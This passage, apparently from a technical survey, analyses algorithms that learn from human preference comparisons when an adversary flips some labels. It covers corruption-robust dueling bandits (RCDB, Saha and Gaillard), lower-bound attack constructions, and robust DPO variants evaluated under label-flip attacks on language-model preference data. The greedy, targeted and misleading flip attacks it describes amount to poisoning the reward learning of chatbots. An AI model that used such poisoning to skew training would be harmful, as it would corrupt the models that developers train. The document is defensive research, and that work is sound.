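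Ratings have the same weakness. According to *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, corrupting a number of early ratings proportional to log T can make an elimination algorithm discard the best option. If the learner knows an upper bound C on the corruption, it can widen the margin of error by C/n. The same fix works for duels, but the learner then needs more duels even when none are corrupted. In the example, allowing for 250 flips raises the number of clean duels needed from about 1,240 to about 5,200.

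If C is unknown, the learner can run several copies of the elimination algorithm and use each copy half as often as the one before. With 64 false ratings, a copy that makes one choice in 64 will receive only about one of them. When a slow copy discards an option, all the faster copies discard it too. This eventually corrects the fast copies' mistakes. Until then they can keep choosing a poor option, so the regret can be many times C.

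### Keeping every option in play

The algorithm for ratings in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) never permanently eliminates an option. It works in epochs of increasing length. In each epoch, it estimates how far each option trails the best, using only that epoch's ratings. In the next epoch, it shows options at random, with probability inversely proportional to the square of that estimated gap. An option that false ratings have pushed down is therefore still shown, and its estimate can recover.

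Discarding old data lets an adversary who corrupts a whole epoch erase everything learned so far. In the next epoch the learner shows all K options about equally often, which can add regret on the order of K times the corruption.

Agarwal and colleagues adapt this approach to duels. Their algorithm keeps one option as the anchor, its current guess at the Condorcet winner, and estimates the margin of every option:

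1. At the start of an epoch, it gives each option a probability proportional to one over its estimated margin squared.
2. In each round, it draws a challenger with these probabilities and shows it against the anchor.
3. If the challenger has now won most of all its duels with the anchor, including those in earlier epochs, it becomes the new anchor.
4. At the end of the epoch, it estimates the margins again from that epoch's duels with the anchors. If one option was the anchor at least half the time, it uses only the duels against that option.

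The adversary is weak in the sense that it must make its reversals before the algorithm draws the challenger, although it knows all past choices and sees the true result of every possible duel in the current round. It can predict the anchor but not the challenger, so to be sure of turning a win for the anchor into a loss, it would have to reverse every duel the anchor was about to win. Each of those reversals that involves the Condorcet winner adds to C.

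With high probability, and leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

K²C/m_min + Σ (K²/m²) log(K/m) + Σ (log T)/m,

where the sums run over the inferior options and m_min is the smallest margin. (The paper's conclusion has m instead of m² in the middle term, but its theorem has m².) The algorithm doesn't need to know C, and flips in duels between two inferior options don't count towards it.

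The factor C/m_min comes from the duels that decide which option is the anchor. In n duels with an inferior option, the best option's wins exceed its losses by 2mn on average, and each flip reduces this lead by 2. So C flips can keep the best option behind for about C/m duels. Each time the best option stops being the anchor, the algorithm may need about K rounds to draw it as a challenger again, which contributes one factor of K. Meanwhile, the algorithm measures the other options against the wrong anchor, and the resulting errors in up to K margins contribute a second factor of K.

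The constants in the proof are also large. With ten options, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the first epoch would last about 1.4 million rounds, so the algorithm would draw challengers uniformly for the entire run. Anyone using it would need smaller constants, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Two bandit learners that play each other

Saha and Gaillard use two ordinary bandit learners rather than a new algorithm for duels. One learner picks the first option and the other picks the second, neither knowing the other's current choice. After the duel, each learner's loss is 0 if its option won, 1 if its option lost, and one half if both picked the same option. Each learner therefore receives a number for the option it chose, as it would with ratings.

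To see how their regrets add up to the regret of the duels, compare the two learners with a fixed option k. Their losses in a round always add up to 1. If the first learner had played k against the second learner's option, its expected loss would have been 1 − P(k beats the second option), and the same holds for the second learner with the options exchanged. By not playing k, the two learners together therefore lose an extra

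P(k beats the first option) + P(k beats the second option) − 1.

If k is the Condorcet winner, this is the sum of the margins of the two options shown, which is twice the regret of the duel. The expected regret of the duels is therefore half the sum of the two learners' expected regrets.

Hilgendorf writes that Ailon, Karnin and Joachims proposed this idea, "sparring" between two bandit learners, in 2014 and found that it worked well in experiments, but gave no theoretical guarantee. One difficulty is that an option's average loss changes as the other learner changes its choices. A mediocre chatbot may win most of its duels early on and lose most of them once the other learner has settled on the best chatbot. Standard bandit algorithms assume that each option's average loss is constant, while algorithms that tolerate arbitrary changes usually guarantee only a regret of order √(KT).

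Saha and Gaillard solve this with an algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin that has both kinds of guarantee. It divides each observed loss by the probability of choosing that option, so a loss of 1 for an option chosen 5% of the time counts as 20. This makes up for the many rounds in which it didn't choose the option. No option's probability reaches zero, so the algorithm can recover from early flips. Its regret is of order √(KT) in the worst case, but grows only with log T if the regret is at least the total margin of the options chosen, up to an error of C.

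Duels with a Condorcet winner meet this condition with no error, because their regret is defined by the margins. Flips can change the regret calculated from recorded results by at most C, which adds C to the guarantee. Converting the recorded regret back into true regret adds C again. The expected regret is therefore at most

Σ (4 log T + 12)/m + 4 log T + 1/m_min + 1.5√K + 8 + 2C.

For ten chatbots, margins of 0.1, a million rounds and 100 flips, this is about 6,300, of which the flips account for 200. The maximum possible loss is 100,000. In the bound of Agarwal and colleagues, the first term is 100,000 and the second is 414,000, before constants. Their measure adds the two margins instead of averaging them, which raises the maximum possible loss to 200,000. Their bound exceeds that, so it gives no information here.

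The newer bound is better because a flip no longer adds more regret when there are many options or small margins. It also lacks the K²/m² term, which is large even without an adversary. Under the newer bound, the average regret per round shrinks to zero whenever the fraction of rounds with flips does, while the older bound guarantees this only when C is small compared with m_min·T/K².

The guarantee of Agarwal and colleagues holds with high probability, while Saha and Gaillard bound only the average loss over many runs, so individual runs could occasionally have large losses. Saha and Gaillard's proof also requires that the adversary decide whether to flip the result before seeing the chosen pair. Otherwise, dividing by the probability of each choice would no longer give correct loss estimates on average.

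In simulations with ten options and Bradley-Terry preferences, Saha and Gaillard's algorithm had the lowest regret of the five algorithms tested when 20% or 40% of the results were flipped at random. The comparison didn't include the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues. It also didn't test a deliberate attack, since random flips at these rates don't change which option is best.

### Duels beside ratings

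The table shows the part of each regret bound that depends on C, omitting logarithms and all constants except the 2 in the last row. The example has ten options, and the best one has either a margin or a lead in average rating of 0.1 over each of the others.

| Source | Feedback | Term due to corruption | Multiple of C in the example | Guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* | Ratings | KC·Σ 1/m | 900 | With high probability |
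| Gupta and colleagues | Ratings | KC | 10 | With high probability |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Duels | K²C/m_min | 1,000 | With high probability |
| Saha and Gaillard | Duels | 2C | 2 | On average |

All four bounds also contain a term that is, up to further logarithmic factors, of order Σ (log T)/m, the usual regret without corruption.

The papers count C differently, but this doesn't distort the comparison much. Saha and Gaillard's proof also works if C counts only the largest alteration in each round, because a round's regret involves only two of the winner's duels and the proof averages them.

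The table shows that corruption need not do more harm with duels than with ratings, at least against a weak adversary and with a Condorcet winner. The last row doesn't show that duels are safer, because Saha and Gaillard started from a more recent bandit algorithm, and the same argument gives an additive term in C for ratings.

A learner cannot avoid losing an amount proportional to C with either duels or ratings. For duels, the earlier adversary who makes a 60% win rate look like 40% uses 2m flips per round on average, so C flips last for C/(2m) rounds. During those rounds, the results look exactly as they would if the other chatbot were better and nobody had changed anything. In any round, the regrets in these two situations add up to m, whichever pair the learner shows. Over C/(2m) rounds they add up to C/2, so the learner must lose at least C/4 in one of the two situations. Gupta and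 colleagues prove a similar lower bound for ratings.

A small slope bound κ also does much less harm when a learner duels options from a fixed set than when it has to estimate rewards. None of the bounds for duels contains κ, because the learner only has to find out which option wins, not by how much. But the regret is measured in win probability, which is nearly the same for a poor option as for a terrible one. With Bradley-Terry rewards between −3 and 3, the reward gap is between 4 and about 12 times the margin, so converting the regret into rewards multiplies it by at most about 12, whereas 1/κ is about 405.

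Papers also differ in which rewards they use to compute regret. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* uses the altered ratings, as if the learner really received them. Gupta and colleagues use the true average rewards, arguing that fake clicks and reviews shouldn't count as successes. The two measures differ by at most about C, so the choice matters little when corruption is rare.

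When there are many flips, it matters a great deal whether regret is measured by the recorded results or by what users actually prefer. Saha and Gaillard's algorithm has an expected regret of at most 4√(KT) + 1 on the recorded results, or about 12,650 for ten options and a million rounds, however many results the adversary reverses. No algorithm has such a limit when regret is measured by users' actual preferences, because the loss of at least C/4 grows with the number of flips. Saha and Gaillard use this difference to explain why Zimmert and Seldin's original result for ratings looks better than theirs when C is large. That result has C under a square root, but it bounds the regret on the corrupted feedback.

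## Choosing duels when options are described by features

The methods for a fixed set of options learn about each option separately, so they can't handle a chatbot that gets a new prompt every round and could answer it in countless ways. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the result of a duel between two answers about tax law also affects the estimates for answers on other subjects, even when that result is false. Di and colleagues presented robust contextual dueling bandits (RCDB), an algorithm for this setting, at ICML 2025. It allows for up to C flips by a strong adversary, who sees the pair and the true result before deciding whether to flip it.

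### One round of RCDB

The reward is again r = η·φ, with feature vectors of length at most 1 and unknown reward weights η of length at most B. For each past duel, the learner stores the feature difference v, the recorded label o (1 if the first answer won, 0 if it lost) and a duel weight w between 0 and 1. It also keeps the matrix

V = λI + κ · (sum of w·vvᵀ over past duels).

The matrix V is a cautious version of H, the matrix that measures how precisely the data determine the reward weights. It uses the slope bound κ in place of each pair's actual slope. The uncertainty of a feature difference v between two answers is U(v) = √(vᵀV⁻¹v), which is large when the answers differ in features that past duels have hardly tested.

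Each round has four steps:

1. The learner fits η by solving λη + (sum of w(σ(η·v) − o)v over past duels) = 0. If every w were 1, this would be ordinary maximum likelihood with a penalty on large reward weights.
2. It reads the new prompt and picks the answers a and b with the highest value of η·(φ(a) + φ(b)) + β·U(φ(a) − φ(b)).
3. It shows the pair and receives a label, which the adversary may have flipped.
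4. It gives the duel the weight w = min{1, α/U(v)}.

The constants α and β have new meanings here. α caps the effect of a single label, and β is a confidence radius, the margin of error allowed for the learner's estimates.

RCDB's weight for a duel depends only on which pairs the learner has shown, not on the current label. Like Trim-K, it therefore avoids a problem with fit-based methods, where coordinated flips make uncorrupted labels look corrupted. But it also discounts an uncorrupted label on an unfamiliar pair as heavily as a corrupted one.

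### How the weight caps the effect of a flip

A flip shifts the sum in step 1 by a vector of the same length as wv. Suppose V is 100 in the direction of "cites a source" and 1 in the direction of "written in Zulu", the two features don't interact, and α is 0.1. The last two columns show how far one flip can move each feature's estimated reward weight.

| The answers differ in | V | Uncertainty | Duel weight | Largest shift if w = 1 | Largest shift with the duel weight |
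|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing a source | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Zulu or English | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

In both rows, the duel weight limits the shift to at most α times the uncertainty. A flip about Zulu can still move the estimate further than a flip about sources, but only in proportion to the learner's uncertainty about Zulu.

The same limit applies when answers differ in several features, and it keeps holding in later rounds, because new duels can only increase V and so reduce the uncertainty of old ones. Even if all C flips push in the same direction, they add at most αC to the error, measured in units of uncertainty. Di and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated gap between any two answers is always within β times its uncertainty of the true gap, where

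β = √λ·B + αC + √(d·log((1 + 2T/λ)/δ)/κ).

The three terms allow for the penalty on large reward weights, the flips, and the ordinary randomness of raters' choices.

### Why α is close to √d/C

A smaller α reduces the damage from flips but makes the learner discard more honest information. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most of order

β√(dT/κ) + dβ/(ακ).

The second term covers the rounds with discounted labels. In those rounds the learner reduces its uncertainty more slowly, so it has to show inferior answers for longer.

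Di and colleagues choose α = √d/(C√κ). The allowance for flips, αC, is then √(d/κ) for any C, so β no longer grows with the number of flips. With ten features, rewards between −1 and 1, a million rounds, 100 flips and δ = 1%, α is about 0.098. The flips then add about 10 to β, compared with 43 for ordinary randomness. Without duel weights, each flip could add up to 2, so the allowance for 100 flips would be 200.

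If α were ten times as large, the flips would add 98 to β. If it were a tenth as large, they would add only 1, but the regret from the discounted rounds would be about eight times as high.

Even with the recommended α, the learner gives very little weight to labels about features that few earlier pairs have tested. In the example, if two answers differ by 1 in a feature that no earlier pair has tested, their label gets a weight of about 0.1. A new label about that feature gets full weight only after about 1,800 such duels.

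### Reward from the sum, uncertainty from the difference

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) developed the same weight for ratings rather than duels in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. The learner shows one option, receives a number and fits the reward by weighted least squares. It picks the option with the highest η·φ + βU(φ), so the same feature vector determines both the estimated reward and the uncertainty. An option with a high estimated reward and high uncertainty scores well on both terms, and a rating of it reduces the uncertainty that raised its score.

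In a duel, both answers count towards the regret, so the estimated reward depends on the sum of their feature vectors. The label provides information only about their difference. The learner therefore looks for two answers that are both good but differ in features whose effect on the reward is still uncertain.

The next table applies the rule to the three answers about the South African president, with estimated rewards of 2.00 for the cautious answer, 1.51 for the bare one and 0 for the outdated one. The uncertainties are made up.

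| Pair | Sum of estimated rewards | Uncertainty of the gap | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 2 | Score, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and cautious | 4.00 | 0 | **4.00** | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Cautious and bare | 3.51 | 0.4 | 3.91 | **4.31** | 5.51 |
| Cautious and outdated | 2.00 | 0.9 | 2.90 | 3.80 | **6.50** |
| Bare and outdated | 1.51 | 0.8 | 2.31 | 3.11 | 5.51 |

Allowing for flipped preferences increases β, which makes the learner more likely to show answers that look poor. This lowers reward even when no preferences are flipped.

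With β = 1, the learner shows the cautious answer against itself because the bare answer trails by 0.49, more than the largest plausible error of 0.4. This duel provides no information, but it is the right choice if β is large enough for the error bound to hold. In general, the rule keeps the regret of a round below 2β times the uncertainty of the pair shown, so the learner loses a lot only in rounds from which it can also learn a lot. If the adversary makes more flips than β allows for, this guarantee no longer holds, and the learner may keep showing a poor answer against itself.

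### What RCDB guarantees, and what no method can beat

With the recommended α, the regret of RCDB is at most of order

(d√T + dC)/κ,

leaving out logarithms. Flips add to the regret that the learner would have had anyway, instead of multiplying it. He and colleagues explain that earlier methods for ratings with changing options had a term of order C√T unless they made special assumptions or needed impractical computations. For 100 flips in a million rounds, C√T is 100,000, while √T + C is 1,100.

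The constants in the bound are still large. In the example with ten features and 100 flips, the proof gives a bound of about 11 million, although no learner could lose more than 4 million. The bound becomes smaller than the largest possible loss only after six or seven million rounds.

Di and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this order for every link function. Their argument about flips uses d options with one feature each. One option, picked at random, has a reward of 1/4 and the others have 0. The link is a straight line with slope 1, so the best option wins 75% of its duels. The adversary flips enough of those results to lower its win rate to 50%, which makes all the options look the same.

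Suppose there are 100 options. The learner picks two per round, which fills 2,500 places in 1,250 rounds, so at least half of the options appear in fewer than 50 rounds. If the best option is among them, the adversary needed fewer than 50 flips to hide it, and the learner has lost at least 600. With twice as many options, the adversary could hide the best one for twice as long on the same budget.

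The factor d arises because a strong adversary uses its budget only when the learner shows the best option. Flips add only 2C to Saha and Gaillard's bound, but their weak adversary has to use some of its budget in every round to hide the best option.

The factor 1/κ in the lower bound comes from rescaling. Di and colleagues multiply the link's slope by κ and the rewards by 1/κ, which leaves all win rates the same but makes the reward lost by each mistake 1/κ times as large. Their link has a slope of κ even for close pairs, where the logistic link has a slope of 0.25, so the lower bound doesn't rule out a better result for the Bradley-Terry model.

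For ratings, He and colleagues prove an upper bound of order d√T + dC, without the factor 1/κ, and cite matching lower bounds. However, their C is the total size of all alterations. The duel weight doesn't protect a learner from one very large false rating unless the rating scale is bounded.

For ratings, He and colleagues prove a better bound when the best option is better than every inferior one by at least some g > 0 in every round. The d√T term then becomes d²/g, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the corruption term remains dC.

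Di and colleagues also consider rewards that aren't exactly linear in the features. If the linear model is off by at most m in each round, the misfit acts like a total corruption of at most mT and can add as much as dmT to the regret. Methods designed only for misfit reduce this to √d·mT, which is ten times smaller with 100 features. RCDB relies on linear rewards and known features, and Di and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. RCDB must also search all pairs of candidate answers in every round, which is easy for 32 answers but not for every text a chatbot could write.

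### A version for the Bradley-Terry model

RCDB treats every duel as if its slope were κ, although a learner that has become good at choosing mostly shows close pairs. RCDB-S, the sigmoid version, estimates each duel's slope separately. It adds β times the uncertainty to the absolute estimated gap to get the largest plausible gap, then uses the slope at that point or κ, whichever is larger. Since the logistic slope falls as the gap grows, this estimate doesn't exceed the true slope if the confidence radius is large enough.

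RCDB-S uses these slopes in the matrix that determines which pair to show. Its regret is at most of order

dB^1.5·√T + dBC/κ + d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ).

The term that grows with T no longer contains κ. For rewards between −3 and 3, B^1.5 is 5.2, while 1/κ is 405. The corruption term still contains the factor 1/κ, because a strong adversary can concentrate its flips on pairs where one option is much better than the other. Di and colleagues don't prove that this factor is unavoidable under the logistic link.

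The last term doesn't grow with T, apart from logarithms, but it can be very large. It comes from early rounds, when the learner still shows answers of very different quality. The table gives each term's size for ten features, a million rounds and 1,000 flips, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Largest reward B | Term that grows with T | Corruption term | Remaining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
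| He and colleagues, ratings | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | – |
| RCDB | 1 | 95,000 | 95,000 | – |
| RCDB-S | 1 | 10,000 | 95,000 | 10,000 |
| RCDB | 3 | 4.1 million | 4.1 million | – |
| RCDB-S | 3 | 52,000 | 12 million | 149 million |

RCDB-S has the better bound even on clean data after about 14,000 rounds for B = 1 and about 1.4 billion rounds for B = 3. The constants in the proofs also favour RCDB. The bound for RCDB-S shows that lopsided pairs needn't slow down learning in the long run, but it doesn't justify preferring the method in a short experiment with widely spread rewards.

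### When nobody knows the number of flips

The recommended α depends on C, which a developer can't usually observe. Di and colleagues replace C with a tolerance threshold C̄, the largest number of flips the developer wants to withstand. If C is at most C̄, the regret is at most of order (d√T + dC̄)/κ. If C is higher, there is no useful guarantee, and the regret may grow in proportion to T.

The natural choice is C̄ = √T. The allowance for flips then has the same order as the regret on clean data, so this protection changes the bound only by a constant factor. But over a million rounds, √T is only 1,000 flips, or 0.1% of the labels. If raters clicked the wrong button 1% of the time, there would be about 10,000 flips, ten times the threshold. The theorem would no longer apply, though the learner may still do well because random mistakes like these mostly shrink the estimated gaps.

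He and colleagues prove that no method for ratings can do much better against a strong adversary. If an algorithm has expected regret at most R on every clean problem, then on some problem a corruption of order R/d makes its expected regret grow in proportion to T. The best possible R is of order d√T, so an algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean data fails at some corruption level of order √T. This is consistent with the guarantee at C = √T, because the level at which the algorithm must fail can be a multiple of √T, and R contains logarithms.

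The proof compares a clean situation with a corrupted one. In the clean situation, one option has a reward of 1/4 and the other d − 1 have rewards of 1/8. A learner with low regret must show the best option most of the time, so it rarely shows at least one of the others. In the corrupted situation, that rarely shown option has a reward of 3/8 and is the best, but the adversary lowers its rating to 1/8 whenever the learner shows it. The learner therefore receives the same ratings as in the clean situation and makes the same choices.

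For example, suppose there are eleven options, a million rounds and R = 10,000. With probability at least one half, the learner shows the neglected option at most 16,000 times, and the adversary can hide its value with a total corruption of 4,000, or 4√T. The learner then loses at least 123,000. If the algorithm had R = 100,000, the adversary would need a corruption of 40,000. A developer can therefore get more protection against this attack, but only by accepting more regret on clean data.

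Di and colleagues cite this result for duels without proving it separately. The argument seems to apply to duels too, because an adversary who sees the pair can flip just enough of the neglected option's results to make it look mediocre.

It doesn't carry over to a weak adversary, who doesn't know when the learner will try the neglected option and so has to corrupt it in every round. For ratings, He and colleagues note that an existing framework called COBE can turn their algorithm into one that doesn't need to know C. The resulting algorithm's bound is d√T + dC, where C now also counts alterations to options the learner doesn't show.

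### Four attacks in simulation

Di and colleagues tested RCDB on a small artificial problem with five features, 32 options and the logistic link. The true reward weights had length 2, and each run lasted 2,000 rounds. The adversary had 45 flips, about √T, and used them in one of four ways:

- The greedy attack flips the first 45 labels.
- The random attack flips each label with a fixed probability until the budget runs out.
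- The "adversarial" attack flips a label only if the better option won, and leaves the raters' honest upsets alone. Until the budget runs out, every recorded label favours the worse option.
- The misleading attack picks an inferior option and makes it win all its duels.

RCDB had lower average regret over ten runs than the three other algorithms under all four attacks. MaxPairUCB chooses pairs by the same rule but has no duel weights, so RCDB's lower regret suggests that the weights help. CoLSTIM came closest to RCDB under the greedy and random attacks but was the most vulnerable to the misleading one. RCDB's advantage under the greedy attack makes sense because its duel weights are smallest at the start, when every pair is unfamiliar.

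A further test used the greedy attack with 20 to 200 flips, or 1% to 10% of the rounds. Regret grew roughly in proportion to the number of flips, as the theory predicts. RCDB's regret stayed lower than its competitors'.

The other algorithms were tuned separately for each attack, while RCDB's parameter was set from the number of flips alone. The tuning gave the competitors an advantage, but RCDB also had one, because a real learner wouldn't know the number of flips. None of the competitors was designed to withstand flips. The tests also don't show what happens when the adversary exceeds the tolerance threshold, where the theory offers no protection.

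### Raters who improve with practice

A flip budget allows errors at any time, but people who are new to a task may make most of their mistakes early. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the size of the error in round t shrinks like t^(ρ−1), where ρ lies between 0 and 1. A small ρ means that raters improve quickly, and ρ = 1 means that they don't improve at all.

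The sum of such errors over T rounds grows like T^ρ. The paper proves that regret of order max{√T, T^ρ} is unavoidable even if the learner knows ρ, and gives an algorithm that achieves it up to logarithmic factors. Errors that shrink at least as fast as 1/√t therefore don't change the order of the regret. For example, over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, while T^ρ is about 32 for ρ = 0.25 and about 32,000 for ρ = 0.75.

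This agrees with the pattern in RCDB's bound, where corruption starts to matter once C exceeds √T, but the setting is different. The learner chooses from a continuous range of options and improves its choice in small steps instead of estimating reward weights. The reward is concave, meaning each further step in the same direction brings a smaller gain or a larger loss.

### Several imperfect sources

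Developers often collect labels from several raters, or from raters and automated judges together. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that gets one label from each of M sources in every round. The sources all compare the learner's latest output with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's win probability may differ from that of an ideal rater, but these differences add up to at most ω over all T rounds.

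Collecting M labels per round should make learning faster if the sources are accurate, but averaging the labels won't remove a bias the sources share. Shi and colleagues' algorithm gives less weight to some comparisons and has regret of order √(T/M) + ω. They prove that no algorithm can do better than the larger of these two terms, up to logarithmic factors. They also construct a problem on which a learner that simply pools all labels has regret of order min{ω√T, T}.

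Suppose T is a million and ω is 100. With one source, the two terms are 1,000 and 100. With 100 sources, both are 100, and adding more sources helps little. On the problem where simple pooling fails, the regret would be of order 100,000 even with 100 sources.

The assumption about ω is much stricter than it looks. Shi and colleagues want to cover persistent differences between sources, such as two annotators who disagree about how long an answer should be. But they model each source as having its own fixed reward, and they require the limit ω to hold for any sequence of pairs, including one that repeats the most contentious pair in every round. A source can therefore differ from the ideal rater by at most ω/T on any pair, which is 0.0001 in the example. A source that differed by one percentage point in every round would require ω = 10,000.

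The limit ω also adds up changes in the probability of a label, so its units differ from those of a flip budget.

### Protection against the worst outcomes

Average reward can be high despite rare disasters, as when a chatbot gives excellent advice in 99 conversations and dangerous advice in one. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) replaces the average with the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average reward over the worst share ζ of outcomes. With ζ = 0.05, only the worst 5% count, and with ζ = 1, the CVaR is the ordinary average.

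In their setting, each round produces a whole trajectory, and a rater compares it once with a fixed reference trajectory. A strong adversary may flip up to C labels. The learner discounts unfamiliar comparisons in the same way as RCDB, and then chooses the policy with the best CVaR under the most favourable plausible reward. If it knows how its actions affect what happens next, its regret is at most of order

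(d/κ)·√(T/ζ) + dC/(κζ),

apart from smaller terms and logarithms.

As ζ falls, the corruption term grows faster than the term for ordinary randomness, because an error can affect the outcomes that count most. Suppose 100 trajectories are equally likely and the learner overestimates the reward of one of the worst five by 1. The estimated average rises by only 0.01, but the estimated CVaR for ζ = 0.05 rises by up to 0.2, which is 1/ζ times as much. The randomness term grows only with √(1/ζ), because CVaR puts extra weight on the worst trajectories but zero weight on all the others.

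At ζ = 0.05, the term for ordinary randomness is 4.5 times as large as it is for the average reward, and the corruption term is 20 times as large. The two terms are equal when C = √(ζT), which for a million rounds is about 220 flips, compared with 1,000 for the average reward. A developer who cares most about rare failures can therefore tolerate fewer false labels.

If the learner doesn't know how its actions affect later situations, it has to learn this too, which adds a term of order (H/ζ)(SA + S√(AT)) to the bound. Here H is the number of steps per trajectory, S the number of possible situations and A the number of possible actions. This term doesn't contain C, because the adversary can change the labels but not what the learner observes about its surroundings.

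Ni and Lai also simulated four kinds of attack, and their method consistently had lower regret than a version without the duel weights.

Comparing everything with a fixed reference avoids uninformative self-duels. But if the reference is mediocre, the comparisons become more lopsided as the learner improves, and so less informative under the logistic link. Unlike RCDB-S, a learner with such a reference can't rely on close pairs once it has found good answers.

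## What tests on language models and real preference data show

A preference dataset normally records which answer a rater chose but not whether the rater meant to choose it. Researchers can estimate how many labels are wrong by asking the same person twice or by asking several people about the same pair. These estimates can be rough. For example, the 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes from 75 repeated choices, so sampling error alone gives it a margin of about 11 percentage points either way.

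### What disagreement measures

People can disagree for several reasons, so a disagreement rate doesn't measure how often they make errors. If 80% of the votes on a pair go to the first answer, two votes from different people agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time and disagree 32% of the time, whatever the reason for the split.

| Why the votes split 80–20 | Two different raters agree | One rater agrees with an earlier vote |
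|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers the first answer, but a fifth of the labels are flips | 68% | 68% |
| Everyone finds the choice hard and picks the first answer 80% of the time | 68% | 68% |
| Four fifths of raters always prefer the first answer and one fifth always prefer the second | 68% | 100% |

Asking people the same questions again reveals stable differences of opinion, but doesn't separate careless mistakes from hard choices. If a person's repeated answers are independent of one another, people agree with themselves at least as often, on average, as they agree with others. So when people agree with themselves 68% of the time, different people would agree on the same pairs at most 68% of the time. Most of the disagreement between people could remain even if everyone had the same values.

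### When the unusual vote is sincere

Trimming, R3M and reliability weighting can't distinguish the last row of the table from the first, so they may discount people who hold a minority view.

Suppose 1,000 people compare a short answer with a detailed one and vote honestly, and 800 prefer the short answer. If a developer trims the worst-fitting 10% of the votes, the detailed answer loses 100 of its 200 votes, and the short answer's fitted win rate rises from 80% to 89%. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, a model trained with DPO would then give the detailed answer 11% of the time instead of 20%. Trimming 20% of the votes would remove all the votes for the detailed answer.

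One reply is that a single reward can't satisfy both groups anyway, because a policy that maximizes it gives the short answer every time, with or without trimming. Trimming doesn't always favour the larger group either. If a fifth of the raters want the detailed answer and the others choose at random, the detailed answer wins 60% of the votes, and trimming removes votes against it. The worry is therefore strongest where two groups want opposite things and the policy is supposed to reflect how many people want each. A developer who knows who cast each vote could check whether the discounted votes keep coming from the same people, which would be unlikely if the votes were random mistakes.

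Some evidence suggests that discounting honest disagreement does harm. Luo and colleagues simulated honest raters and flipped none of their choices. The error in the estimated reward weights, relative to the length of the true weight vector, was 0.72 for a trimmed fit and 0.16 for plain DPO. The trimmed fit had removed honest votes for the lower-reward output.

When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels in their language-model test, reliability-weighted DPO lowered the weight of 12.8% of the comparisons, but only 24% of those had flipped labels. That share rose to 40% when they flipped 20% of the labels and to 50% when they flipped 30%.

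This doesn't show that the method suppresses human minorities, because the test used UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from an AI model's judgments, and some of the untouched labels may have been wrong. To measure the effect on minorities, researchers would need raters with known and stable differences of opinion. Luo and colleagues recommend at least reporting how many reliable comparisons a method wrongly reverses, a figure they say researchers routinely omit.

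### Results at a 30% flip rate

In early tests from 2024, Bukharin and colleagues tried R3M on simulated robots and a DPO version of it on Llama-2. They reported that it made learning more robust to several kinds of label error. More recent studies compare a wider range of methods.

Luo and colleagues simulated raters with linear rewards and also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on about 27,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, where the preferred answer is the safer one. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* used 160,000 Reddit comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP). Its policy was log-linear, with 384 weights on fixed text features.

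Three of the methods in these studies need a brief explanation:

- Dr. DPO replaces the average loss with a soft minimum, which weights each comparison in proportion to exp(−loss/β′) for a chosen constant β′. Labels that the model already considers likely therefore count more, and surprising labels count less.
- CompassDPO waits until 30% of training is over and then, in each batch, mixes in the loss for the reversed label on the few comparisons that contradict the model most strongly. It also pulls the largest losses in the batch partway down to a threshold, so that a few comparisons can't dominate the update.
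- PLC-DPO estimates how likely each label is to be correct, flipped or a forced choice between equal answers, and mixes the corresponding losses.

The table shows results with 30% of the labels flipped. Only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Simulation: error in reward weights (lower is better) | UltraFeedback: win rate (higher is better) | SafeRLHF: win rate (higher is better) | SHP, random flips: divergence (lower is better) | SHP, targeted flips: divergence (lower is better) |
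|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.728 | 34.5% | 41.8% | 0.041 | 0.289 |
| cDPO | 0.756 | 29.9% | 42.7% | – | – |
| rDPO | 0.436 | 40.0% | 43.0% | 0.010 | 1.079 |
| L1 offsets, as in R3M | 0.406 | – | – | – | – |
| PLC-DPO | 0.424 | 54.0% | – | – | – |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 0.398 | 55.1% | – | – | – |
| Dr. DPO | – | – | 52.9% | 0.082 | 1.066 |
| CompassDPO | – | – | 55.1% | – | – |
| DPO with a penalty | – | – | – | 0.087 | 0.130 |
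| Trim-K | – | – | – | 0.039 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with a penalty | – | – | – | 0.092 | 0.118 |

The UltraFeedback win rate is measured against DPO trained on the original labels, so 50% means the two policies are equally good. The SafeRLHF win rate comes from a different judge, GPT-4.1 mini. Divergence is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy that DPO learns from the original labels and the policy being tested. The penalty keeps the weights near those of the reference policy.

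### Simulated raters

Luo and colleagues simulated 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons with 10 or 50 features and repeated every setting 100 times. cDPO had a larger error than plain DPO at every flip rate. The errors were 0.24 for cDPO and 0.16 for DPO without flips, 0.44 and 0.36 at a 10% flip rate, and 0.88 and 0.87 at 40%. This is expected from the algebra, because cDPO further shrinks reward gaps that flips have already shrunk. The researchers chose cDPO's assumed flip rate using comparisons with correct labels. They presumably left out zero, since cDPO would otherwise have been identical to DPO.

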